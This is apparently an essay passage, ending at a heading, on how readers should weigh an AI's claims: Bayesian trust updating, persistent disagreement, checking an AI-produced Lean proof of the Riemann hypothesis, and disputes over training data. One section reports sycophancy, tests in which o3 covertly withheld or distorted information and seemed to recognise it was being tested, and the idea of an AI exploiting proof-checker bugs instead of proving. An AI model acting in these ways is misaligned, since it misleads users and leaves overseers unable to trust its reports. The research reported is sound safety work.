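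The table shows how many times the AI would say "harmful" in 10,000 hypothetical situations that all look the same to a reader before the AI answers. The reader estimates that the additive is harmful in a share h of them and that the AI is reliable in a share r.

| Situation | Share of the 10,000 | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive harmful, AI reliable | h × r × 0.99 | 693 | 3,465 |
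| Additive harmful, AI slanted | h × (1 − r) × 0.9 | 270 | 1,350 |
| Additive harmless, AI reliable | (1 − h) × r × 0.01 | 63 | 35 |
| Additive harmless, AI slanted | (1 − h) × (1 − r) × 0.9 | 2,430 | 1,350 |
| All situations in which the AI says "harmful" | T (the sum of the four) | 3,456 | 6,200 |

Once the AI has said "harmful", Reader A can ignore every situation except these 3,456. The additive is harmful in 963 of them, so A should now think it 28 percent likely to be harmful. The AI is reliable in 756 of them, so A's trust in it should fall from 70 to 22 percent. The same arithmetic takes Reader B to 78 percent on the additive and 56 percent on the AI. In symbols:

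new belief in harm = h × [0.99r + 0.9(1 − r)] ÷ T

new trust in the AI = r × [0.99h + 0.01(1 − h)] ÷ T

This calculation applies Bayes' rule to the claim and the source together. It adapts a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in which a reliable source never makes a mistake. The multiplication is valid only if the AI's reliability is independent of whether the additive is harmful, which seems a safe assumption for a bread additive.

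The AI is right and Reader A has made no mistake, yet A still thinks the additive is probably safe. The gap between the two readers' views on the additive grew from 40 points to 50, and they now disagree about the AI as well. B's trust in the AI fell even though B did not dispute the verdict, because a slanted AI would give the verdict "harmful" more often than a reliable one.

If the AI had said "harmless", Reader A's trust in it would have risen to 95 percent. Reader A would praise the AI for saying the bread is harmless and call the AI slanted for saying otherwise. Both reactions follow from the arithmetic, though to an observer they would look just like motivated reasoning.

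If A had started 97 percent sure of the AI, the same warning would have raised A's belief in harm to 75 percent. A good record could justify that much confidence, but some successes are much stronger evidence than others. Ten correct warnings would raise a reader's trust only from 70 to 86 percent, because a slanted AI would also correctly warn about most harmful additives. A single correct "harmless" verdict would raise it from 70 to 96 percent, because a slanted AI rarely gives one.

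The track record of the AI in the bread example should make an informed reader well over 70 percent confident in its conclusion, but many people won't know that record or will doubt that it applies to this question.

### How distrust spreads

Suppose the AI next warns about a sweetener that both readers think has a 50 percent chance of being harmful. Reader A, who now has little trust in the AI, should raise that estimate only to 57 percent, while Reader B should raise it to 71 percent. The argument about the preservative has led them to disagree about the sweetener too.

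People seem to judge how reliable a source is by what it says. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked 131 people to rate someone's reliability from 0 to 10 before and after reading a claim that person made. In one example, a nurse recommended either plenty of fluids or Valium for a severe cough. Ratings rose by about half a point after expected claims and fell by 1.1 after unexpected ones. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 other people, the rise was about the same, but the fall was only 0.2, which could have been due to chance.

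Trusting sources more when they confirm what we already believe can divide a population even if everyone in it wants only the truth. In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) simulated agents who started undecided about a claim and received imperfect evidence about it. Some agents gave every source the same fixed trust. Others trusted a source more when its reports matched their beliefs and less when they didn't. Among agents who never communicated, only those who adjusted their trust split into opposing camps of near-certain believers and disbelievers. Communication made the split more common, especially in larger networks.

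Adjusting trust in this way made surprisingly little difference to the agents' accuracy. Judging a source by how its past claims turned out, as developers do with a pregnancy test, would be better. But Hahn and colleagues point out that this requires recurring outcomes that somebody can observe. A question that arises only once, such as whether Oswald murdered Kennedy, has no such outcomes.

### Aumann's theorem and what it assumes

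Two reasonable people might settle a disagreement by telling each other what they think, and Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that under certain conditions they must. If they have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the two probabilities, both know that the other knows them, both know that the other knows that, and so on without end.

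The proof starts with all the situations that remain possible given what is common knowledge, and groups them by what Anna might privately have learned. If it is common knowledge that she gives the event a 60 percent probability, she must give it 60 percent in every group, so its average probability over all these situations is 60 percent. If it is also common knowledge that Ben gives it 30 percent, the same argument makes the average 30 percent. With a shared prior there can be only one average, so the two numbers can't differ.

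Aumann illustrates this with a coin whose bias could have any value, with all values equally likely. One person tosses it once, gets heads, and estimates the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds. The other gets tails and estimates it at one third. When they exchange estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one half. If neither knows how many tosses the other has made, one exchange may not be enough, but they will eventually agree if they keep exchanging revised estimates.

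Later work made this more practical. According to *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that two people can bring their estimates within ε of each other, with a failure probability of δ, after a number of messages proportional to 1/(ε²δ). They would need roughly a thousand messages to have a 90 percent chance of coming within 10 percentage points, however complicated the subject.

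A person and an AI may not share the same prior, as the theorem requires. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) calls this requirement "clearly a very strong assumption" for humans and AIs. If Reader A had reached 10 percent by reading forty safety studies that Reader B had never seen, they could agree by sharing what they had read. If they had started with different priors, the theorem wouldn't apply.

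Two people who state their probabilities make them common knowledge only if each believes the other is honest. Someone who suspects the AI is slanted can't treat a 95 percent probability from it as an honest summary of the evidence. Aumann noted that people who respect each other often disagree, and suggested that each may suspect the other of systematic bias. He also relayed the psychologist Amos Tversky's remark that people may disregard unpleasant information.

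### Disagreement that more data cannot end

Enough shared evidence will bring two people with different priors to agree if both know how to interpret it. But in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) showed that a tiny amount of doubt about how to interpret the evidence can leave them disagreeing forever.

Suppose there were endless studies of the preservative, each of which either finds a link with heart disease or doesn't. Both people would eventually know exactly what share of studies find one. Call that share ρ. Each person's final belief would then be:

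belief in harm = 1 ÷ [1 + (prior odds against harm) × R(ρ)]

R(ρ) is the probability the person assigns to that share if the additive is harmless, divided by the probability they assign to it if the additive is harmful. If R(ρ) is zero, the person becomes certain of harm, whatever their prior. If it is any other finite number, their prior still matters, and more studies won't change that because everyone already knows the share.

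Suppose Anna starts with a one-third probability that the additive is harmful. She is nearly sure that about 75 percent of studies will find a link if it is harmful and 25 percent if it isn't. Ben starts at two thirds and expects 80 and 20 percent. Both allow a tiny chance that the studies are worthless, in which case any share is equally likely. If exactly 75 percent of studies find a link, Anna becomes almost certain that the additive is harmful. Ben expected 80 percent, and because there are endless studies, chance can't explain the difference. He concludes that the studies are worthless and stays at two thirds. Whatever the share, at least one of them will dismiss the evidence, and their final probabilities will be at least a third apart.

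Before the studies begin, Anna is nearly certain that she will learn the truth and Ben won't, while Ben is nearly certain of the opposite. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that for any model in which people know exactly how to read the evidence, some vanishingly small doubt about how to read it would produce lasting disagreement.

The theorem does not mean that every small doubt leads to lasting disagreement. Ben's view is odd, since few people would find 80 percent convincing and 75 percent worthless. When the probability of a surprising share falls off very quickly, as on a normal bell curve, people still come to agree. Disagreement can last when the curve has fatter tails, as it often does when people are unsure of their model as well as the answer. Even then, Acemoglu and colleagues show that beliefs can stay close for a long time before they drift apart, and in practice people act on limited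 data.

Their less formal examples are more persuasive. An inspector who finds nuclear residue at three sites in a country will suspect a secret weapons programme, but if the residue turns up everywhere, the inspector will suspect a faulty detector. Similarly, if the AI called every additive in the supermarket deadly, each new warning would make its warning about bread less believable.

### When small biases produce large distrust

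Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, start with readers who have a small bias and don't know it. These readers judge a source by how often it agrees with their own reasoning about, say, climate change or election fraud. Let a be the accuracy of a reader's own reasoning, measured as its correlation with the truth, and b its political bias. Let α and β be the accuracy and bias of the source. The correlation between the reader's conclusions and the source's reports is then aα + bβ. Readers who believe they are unbiased put all of it down to accuracy and divide by a, which gives:

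trust = α + bβ ÷ a

For example, suppose a reader has an accuracy of 0.2 and a bias of 0.15. The reader gives an unbiased source with an accuracy of 0.8 a trust of 0.8. If another source has an accuracy of only 0.4 but a bias of 0.6 in the reader's direction, the reader gives it a trust of 0.4 + (0.15 × 0.6 ÷ 0.2) = 0.85, and so trusts the worse source more. A reader with the same bias but an accuracy of 0.6 would give the biased source a trust of only 0.55.

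The danger is therefore greatest on subjects where people can work out little for themselves, which is also where they most need an AI. Someone whose only evidence about the preservative is that nobody they know has died from eating bread is very poorly equipped to judge what an AI says about it. Consulting many sources doesn't necessarily help, because they have to judge every source against that same evidence. They can't simply disregard their own judgment either, because Gentzkow and colleagues show that people who trust nothing at the outset, including their own reasoning, can never learn which sources are accurate.

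### Reasons to doubt a real AI

The example's 30 percent chance that the AI is slanted is hypothetical, but people have real reasons to doubt AI systems. One is that they make mistakes that look like correct answers. Even a strong model failed some of the harder physics questions. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that training encourages confident errors. Most tests give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, so always guessing earns a higher score than admitting uncertainty.

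Another reason for distrust is sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with its user whether or not the user is right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. Sycophancy is mainly a reason to doubt answers the user wanted to hear. It might explain why an AI told a campaigner against food additives that the preservative kills people, but it can hardly explain why the AI gave the same answer to the manufacturer's own scientists.

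An AI might also deceive people. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported on tests that gave models a chance to act covertly, for example by withholding or distorting information. OpenAI's o3 did so 13 percent of the time. Further training cut this to 0.4 percent, but the model also seemed to recognise more often that it was being tested, which may explain some of the improvement. An AI that was honest only when it expected someone to check would have an excellent record on the questions people had checked, so that record would be weak evidence that it was honest about the preservative.

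*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that if AI becomes far better than humans at persuasion without being reliably truthful, people will have less reason to trust beliefs they formed by following an argument. Suppose an AI could convince a reader of a true claim 95 percent of the time and of a false one 90 percent of the time. If the reader initially thought a claim had a 10 percent chance of being true, finding the AI's case convincing should raise that estimate only to about 10.5 percent. The reader could sensibly admit to having no answer to the AI's argument and still not believe its conclusion. Taken too far, though, this reasoning would excuse people from listening to any argument, including good arguments against the AI.

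### Companies that profit from belief

AI companies have a financial interest in being believed, because people pay for answers they trust. The companies also run many of the tests of their own models and decide which results to publish. Suppose a company's AI answered 120 of 200 disputed questions correctly. If the company published results for only 60 of the questions, including 57 that the AI got right, it could advertise 95 percent accuracy. Readers already have reason to discount favourable results in studies sponsored by drug makers, and the same caution makes sense for AI companies' results.

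A company's stake in a result matters less when outsiders can check it. Anthropic stood to gain if mathematicians accepted its employee's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the Lean and Mathlib communities could confirm the proof without trusting the company.

The answer the company would prefer also matters. A company that sells AI benefits from being believed in general, but that gives it no obvious reason to call a preservative deadly. It might want publicity for a startling discovery, or it might want to keep food manufacturers as customers. Suppose Reader A suspected that the AI was slanted towards the food industry and, if so, would say "harmful" only 10 percent of the time. The same warning would then raise A's belief in harm from 10 percent to 68 percent, rather than to 28 percent, and A's trust in the AI would rise slightly.

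Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, propose that before people trust an AI as a source of knowledge, it should be demonstrably competent and behave with intellectual virtue, and people should be able to test its claims and show when they are false. All the authors work for Google, which sells AI, so they have an interest in people trusting it. But these conditions are demanding, and a sceptic could use them to argue against relying on the AI about bread, since nobody has a practical way to show that its death count is wrong.

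### Deferring to a source one cannot check

If people refused to believe anything they couldn't check, they would have to give up most of what they know. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that because experts know more than laypeople, "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". He thought this applied to scientists too, since they depend on colleagues' work. On this view, a bread eater who rejects the AI's conclusion after an evening's reading may be less rational than one who simply accepts it.

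But the bread eater still has to decide whom to defer to, especially if the maker produces another AI that calls the preservative safe. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two ways to choose between conflicting experts. A layperson can try to judge the issue itself, which is unpromising because the experts' training gives them a large advantage, or try to judge the experts.

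Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, suggested judging experts by how well they argue, whether other experts agree, their qualifications, the interests that might bias them and their track record. Each of these is harder to use with an AI. A persuasive model may argue well for anything, and several models may agree because they share the same mistakes. Test scores can serve as qualifications, but the seller may have chosen which tests to report. The track record is probably the best guide, if someone independent has kept it and its past questions resemble the new one.

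The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that someone who recognises an authority should let its judgement replace their own reasons. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026), a master's thesis that surveys the debate over AI as an authority, contrasts this with the view that an authority's judgement is one more piece of evidence to weigh with the rest.

The difference would matter even if Reader A became certain the AI was reliable. Combining its warning with A's prior of 10 percent gives 92 percent. If the AI put the probability at 99 percent, then under Zagzebski's approach, A would adopt that figure. This makes sense if A's prior came from safety studies the AI has already taken into account, because using them again would repeat the radiologists' mistake of counting the same shadow twice. It makes less sense for a toxicologist who knows something the AI doesn't. She should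 defer to the AI on everything it has considered, but add what only she knows.

Philosophers also disagree about whether an AI can be an authority. Most accounts of testimony require a speaker who intends to tell someone something, and today's AIs probably have no intentions. Rico Hauswald would revise the definition of an authority to include them. Bell would keep the existing definitions and treat an AI as if it were a human witness when that helps to answer a question, while keeping track of the differences. Those differences can mislead people, as when parents judged a chatbot's strange mistakes as they would a person's. The dispute doesn't affect Readers A and B's calculation, which depends only on how often the AI is right and whether it is biased in one direction.

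### A motive is not a refutation

A person who rejects the AI's conclusion may therefore be biased, or may have reasoned well from a low prior and moderate trust. Even if the AI's supporters could prove that a critic was biased, they would only have explained why the critic objects, not shown that the objection is wrong. In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis coined the name "Bulverism" for this mistake of assuming without argument that someone is wrong and then explaining how they came to be mistaken.

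Motives matter when someone asks to be taken at their word. Collins and colleagues note that even scholars who study fallacies increasingly accept that attacking a speaker's credibility is sometimes reasonable. If the additive maker's spokesman says only that experts have examined the AI's analysis and found it worthless, a regulator should ask who paid them. But if the spokesman would say this whether or not it was true, the statement is not evidence either way, so a regulator who thought the additive was 28 percent likely to be harmful should still think so afterwards.

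People often go further and treat a distrusted speaker's claim as evidence for the opposite. In another of Collins and colleagues' experiments, people found claims less convincing after learning they came from an unreliable source, such as a drug addict recommending valium for a cough. Ratings fell by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and by 1.7 in a repeat of the experiment. Lowering belief in a claim because of who made it would be right only if such speakers were wrong more often than chance. Even a company that denies every accusation will be correct whenever an accusation is false.

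Critics' motives matter much less when others can check their arguments. A hostile critic may even be useful. If the maker spent 10 million dollars looking for errors in the AI's analysis and produced only vague complaints, a regulator would have some reason to trust the analysis more.

The maker can make the same accusation. It can say that the AI company wants customers, the rival firm wants to sell its own preservative, and campaigners have hoped for years to hear that packaged bread is deadly. All of this may be true, and so may everything the campaigners say about the maker's profits, but none of it shows whether the preservative kills people. If the toxicologist who cleared the additive points out that one country changed how its doctors record heart disease, the regulator has to find out whether the AI allowed for the change, even if the toxicologist wants the AI to be wrong.

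## Checking conclusions that humans cannot follow

The regulator can find out whether the AI allowed for a change in how one country records heart disease, but nobody can check the whole analysis that way. People rely on many conclusions they can't follow, as long as they can check them some other way. How well they can do that depends largely on the kind of conclusion. The table starts with the kind that is easiest to check.

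| Conclusion | How people can check it | What a doubter can still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A computer checks every step | Whether the formal statement means what it should, and whether the checker has a bug |
| Calculation or quick experiment | Someone else repeats it within days or weeks | Whether they did it properly, and whether the result holds outside the laboratory |
| Scored forecast | People wait and compare it with what happened | Whether the forecaster was lucky, and whether the next question is similar |
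| Slow or one-off causal claim | Researchers compare groups or places over many years | Whether something else caused the difference |
| Moral or philosophical claim | People examine whether it follows from its premises | Any of the premises |

The order is only rough, since some forecasts are easier to check than some experiments.

### What a proof checker can establish

A formal proof spells out every step from a few basic assumptions, called axioms, to the theorem. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, you write the numbers as 2k and 2m, add them to get 2k + 2m, and rewrite that as 2(k + m), which is even. In Lean, each step has to follow from a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem. A small program called the kernel checks the steps one at a time, "without concern for how those steps were conceived" (*Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, 2026). It checks them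 the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and however long the proof is.

The kernel does not check whether the theorem means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Someone could easily write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement would be false. Lean would still accept it as properly written. *ProofStudio* (2026) describes the general problem as the difference between verification, which establishes that a statement follows from its assumptions, and validation, which checks whether the statement means what people intended.

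That slip would at least be harmless, because nobody could prove the false statement. Code that proves something true but less impressive than the advertised theorem is more worrying. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers. According to Xena, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. Someone who heard that the paper had been "checked in Lean" could easily think the computer had checked more than it had.

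Even experts sometimes struggle to read a theorem's formal statement. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement in Lean depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important definitions. He thought the best evidence that they were right was that Axiom's code could prove the theorem from them.

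A formal proof can also differ from the written proof that comes with it. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, did not match the written one. The theorem can still be true, but the Lean check then gives readers no reason to trust the written argument.

### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

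Alpöge avoided this last problem by releasing no written proof, and the Riemann hypothesis is unusually easy to state. It concerns the zeta function, which assigns a value to every complex number s except 1. (A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part.) The hypothesis is that whenever this value is zero, either s is one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, or its real part is exactly 1/2. Stating this takes two lines of Lean, which Alpöge and Claude did not write because they were already in Mathlib, the community's library. The Lean and Mathlib communities pointed out that experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted those lines.

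A doubter could still ask whether the 17 million lines proved that statement. Andrew Sutherland of MIT rebuilt the proof from the published code on the day of its release. He reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the proof needed only Lean's three standard axioms. Two independently written kernels also accepted it. Older versions of two checkers could not process one of the definitions, and five files passed a third checker only after he raised its limit on the number of steps. Two of the checks were still running that evening.

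By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file. Checks with two separate tools had shown that its theorem matched the one in Mathlib. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the communities' joint statement certifying the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reported the same result from computers at the University of Waterloo and listed several other rebuilds.

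Lean itself could have been wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) had shown in September that a bug made Lean display a tiny bogus proof of the theorem as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, which Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof.

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel that year. Some people wondered whether an AI might exploit one instead of writing the requested proof, although Breitner had never seen an AI try this unless someone told it to. The usual protection is to run the proof through several checkers by different programmers, which are unlikely to all have the same bug. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof as long as ordinary set theory is sound. Con-leche accepted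 the Riemann proof in under four minutes.

If several independent checkers accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, anyone who thinks it has not been proved must believe that all the checkers failed on that proof or that set theory is faulty. A fault in set theory would also undermine most of modern mathematics.

### What the critics disputed

The best-known critics did not call the proof wrong. The Association for Human Mathematics came closest to doubting it, objecting in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no mathematician could "confirm with full certainty that the proof is correct". This counts as rejection because it claims that the conclusion has not been shown. The objection was reasonable on 20 November, when the proof was a few hours old and some checks were unfinished.

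The objection is harder to defend after the certification. If certainty required a person to have followed every step, as the association might reply, many proofs by humans would fail that test too. De Toffoli and Duede describe ordinary proofs as often incomplete and full of unstated assumptions and small mistakes, and the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) notes that no researcher can personally verify every result. The association also described Alpöge's code as "confirming the Riemann Hypothesis" in the same statement.

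The association also argued that no human could reasonably claim to be responsible for such a document, or even to understand it. When a mathematician publishes a proof, colleagues can ask her to explain a step or repair a gap. Alpöge put his name to the proof, but acknowledged releasing it before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) thought it would help that people at least had a human author to ask.

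Even if every member of the association became certain that the theorem was true, they could still complain that nobody understood the proof and that AI companies were gaining too much power over research. Those complaints take up most of the statement, so the association was mainly disputing the proof's worth and how Anthropic had produced it.

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede make the most careful argument about a proof's worth in *After Math* (2026), which distinguishes logical proofs from intelligible ones. They were writing in September about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, but their argument applies equally to the Riemann hypothesis. A machine can check a logical proof without understanding it, and they accept that a formal proof of this kind "secures certainty". An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas that they can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. Before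 AI companies began producing proofs, mathematicians had nearly always produced the two together, because nobody could write an enormous logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true.

De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real solution must both prove its conclusion and be intelligible to people, so an AI that produces only a logical proof has given an answer but not solved the problem. When they claim that AI did not really solve a problem, they mostly do not doubt the answer. They also recognise the opposite failing, in which a brilliant and readable argument never quite establishes that its conclusion is true.

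Other mathematicians put reliability first. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) wrote that what matters to him is that mathematics is consistent and that science and civilisation can rely on it. He had good reason to value a mechanical check. In 1998 he announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. After several years the referees were only 99 percent certain it was correct, and he then led a project to formalise it. According to Lean (2026), Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, also had "small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs, and a team verified it in Lean without fully understanding it. By contrast, *Epistemic Value of Proof* treats formal correctness as secondary to the other purposes of a proof. More checking won't settle this disagreement, since both sides can accept everything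 the kernel has established.

The complaint about understanding may weaken with time. On the day the Riemann result was announced, Tao ranked it last of three new results by how well people had "digested" them, behind a result about fluids with a readable proof and another whose paper still needed work. Within days, Rubinstein posted a readable 265-page guide to the Riemann proof, written with help from three AI models, though it leaves thirteen of the necessary claims unproved. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a version of the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. All six kernels in Rubinstein's check accepted this shorter version. An independent atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the original argument into fourteen components and traces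 the main difficulty to a single estimate about prime numbers.

Other people may believe the proof and still decline to act on it. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million-dollar prize for a solution since 2000. In *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, Forshaw (2026) reported in December that the institute had not decided whether to pay, because it drew up its rules before anyone expected AI to win. The institute could accept the theorem and withhold the prize without contradicting itself.

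Mathematicians demanded more of this proof than they do of most human ones. In a November 2025 discussion (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), the mathematician Timothy Chow worried that requiring formal checks only for AI-generated proofs would be a double standard. On reflection, he thought this might not be so bad, since it could win support for proof checkers. A stricter standard can also be justified if AI makes it easy to produce convincing but flawed arguments. The standard would become unfair if critics kept rejecting proofs that had met it.

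Many mathematicians have a large stake in whether AI can solve the hardest problems, because if it can, there may be no need for human mathematicians. De Toffoli and Duede note that people hoping to enter the profession are particularly concerned. But we can't infer from this concern why any particular critic objects to the Riemann proof, and professional mathematicians were among those who rebuilt the proof and confirmed that it was correct.

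### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had a similar argument fifty years ago. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that people could read, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years until Percy Heawood found a mistake.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the theorem in 1976. They supposed that some maps needed five colours and showed that the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. A computer then showed that none of these arrangements could appear in that map, so no map needs five colours. This took the computer more than a thousand hours, and nobody could repeat its work by hand.

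Some objectors questioned whether this was enough to establish the theorem. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the proof relied partly on a kind of computer experiment, and that accepting it meant changing the idea of a proof. Others questioned the proof's value. The mathematician Paul Halmos compared the computer to an oracle and complained that people had learned little from the proof. In *Four Colours Suffice* (2002), Robin Wilson recounts that after Haken's son lectured on the proof, the older listeners distrusted the computer, while the younger ones distrusted the hundreds of pages of hand calculations.

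The younger listeners had a point, since people are also bad at long calculations. In the 1990s another team produced a simpler computer proof, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal one. That left very little reason to doubt the theorem, but it did not explain why four colours are enough, which is what Halmos wanted to understand.

The four-colour theorem got a formal proof only in 2005, 29 years after Appel and Haken first proved it, while the Riemann hypothesis had one from the start. Appel and Haken could explain their whole strategy, and only the long list of cases was too much for a human reader. By contrast, a computer had checked every step of the Riemann proof before anyone could fully explain its strategy. It was therefore more natural to doubt the result in 1976 than it is now, when people are more naturally inclined to complain that they don't understand the proof.

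### Calculations and experiments

No proof-checking software verifies an ordinary physics calculation, so someone has to redo it. A typical problem in TheoPhysEval, a physics test by Chandra and colleagues, would take a world expert up to about a day to solve. When GPT-6 Astra disagreed with the experts' solutions, the experts were sometimes wrong.

These disputes were easy to settle because a calculation has identifiable steps. An expert may overlook an error for months and still recognise it within minutes once someone points to the line, so nobody has to decide whether the AI or the expert is generally more reliable. But this works only if someone re-examines the disagreement. If Chandra and colleagues had assumed that the answer key was right, they would have reported a lower score for the AI and never discovered the mistakes.

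People can test an AI's conclusion with a quick experiment, without following its reasoning. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), Jonathan Stokes and colleagues trained a model to predict which chemicals stop bacteria from growing. They tested 99 of the compounds it rated most highly, and 51 worked against the bacterium *E. coli*. Someone who thought the model was useless would have had to explain that result or find a fault in the laboratory work. A doubter could more plausibly object that a chemical may work in a dish but fail in a patient. One of the compounds, halicin, also cleared infections in mice, which answers part of this objection but doesn't show that it is safe and effective in people.

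### Forecasts, causes and values

Forecasts take longer to check, and a single success shows little. Suppose an AI gets nine out of ten yes-or-no forecasts right. A forecaster who is right only 70 percent of the time in the long run has about a 15 percent chance of doing at least that well. Luck would be a very poor explanation for ninety out of a hundred, but a doubter could still say that those questions were easier than the one now in dispute. Many important forecasts are also conditional. If the AI predicts that deaths will fall after a ban on the preservative, but the regulator never bans it, nobody can score the prediction.

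Claims about causes are even harder to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. That is why the reanalysis of the Harvard air pollution study left room for doubt about which pollutant was responsible. Redoing the calculations could show that Harvard's researchers had analysed their data correctly, but not what would have happened to the same people in cleaner air.

It isn't clear what people could observe that would show a moral claim to be right or wrong. Suppose the AI concluded that the regulator ought to ban the preservative, even though bread would go stale faster and cost poor families more. A proof checker could confirm that this follows from a premise such as "regulators should prevent as many deaths as possible". But someone who disliked the conclusion could accept the logic and reject the premise, perhaps because the premise would also require banning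 motorcycles.

An AI could still be useful in such an argument. It might show someone that two of their principles contradict each other, and they could check that for themselves. They would still have to choose which principle to give up. People would also find it hard to establish that an AI was superhuman at ethics, because they would need correct moral answers to compare with the AI's.

### A check for the preservative

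The AI's conclusion about the bread is a slow causal claim, and a particularly difficult one to test. The obvious check is a trial in which half the participants eat bread with the preservative and half eat bread without it. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 people die of heart disease each year, which is roughly the American rate, and the preservative adds 1 death per 100,000. The usual formula for the size of each group is:

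years of observation needed = 2 × p × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here p is the yearly death rate of 0.002 and d is the difference of 0.00001. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. The result is about 314 million years of observation in each group. A ten-year trial would therefore need about 31 million people to eat each kind of bread for the full ten years.

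A regulator could instead wait for another country to ban the preservative and see what happens. In a country of 60 million people, about 120,000 would die of heart disease each year. If the AI is right, a ban would prevent 600 of those deaths, or half a percent. A mild winter or a better heart drug could easily have a bigger effect, so both the preservative's maker and the AI's supporters could attribute an unwelcome result to something other than the ban.

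Animal studies would not settle the question either. A few hundred rats on a normal diet could not reveal a risk of 1 in 100,000, so toxicologists give them far larger doses. The toxicologist who cleared the preservative could point out that the rats survived a hundred times the human dose. The AI's supporters could reply that a two-year rat study may not show what eating the bread for forty years does to a human heart. Without a decisive test, the two sides would have to argue about the analysis and the AI that produced it.

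## Why disputes over training data can go on without end

If nobody can run a decisive test on the preservative, people soon start arguing about the AI and its training data. Whatever the AI concluded, the preservative's maker can say it was trained on bad data, and sometimes this is true. Outsiders usually can't see the data, and even the company that collected it could never read it all.

### Six places to object

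An AI's answer about bread depends on decisions its developers made long before anyone asked the question. The table shows how a critic could object to each decision.

| Stage | What the developers decide | What a critic could say about the bread finding |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Which websites, books and records to copy | Campaigners write about additives, while contented bread eaters write nothing |
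| Filtering | What to delete as spam, repetition or harmful text | The filter threw out the industry's safety reports as advertising |
| Weighting | How often the model sees each source | It saw journals that favour alarming results several times over |
| Human ratings | Who scores the model's answers, and by what rules | The raters preferred answers that sounded careful about health |
| Fine-tuning examples | Which answers the model should imitate | The examples taught it to look for hidden dangers |
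| Standing instructions | What text the company puts before every question | The company told it to distrust regulators |

Some of these choices have large effects. In 2020, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Wikipedia about 3.4 times over, but on less than half of a much larger collection of web pages. People's ratings of a model's answers leave even more room for argument. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) describes how people rank four to nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst, and notes that their choices are highly subjective. OpenAI used such rankings for 33,000 prompts to train an early assistant.

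A slanted answer can come from the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) rather than the training data, but the user can't tell which. Developers disclose only part of what they do, so according to Timoneda, an outsider usually can't tell which step produced a given answer.

### One failed test, several suspects

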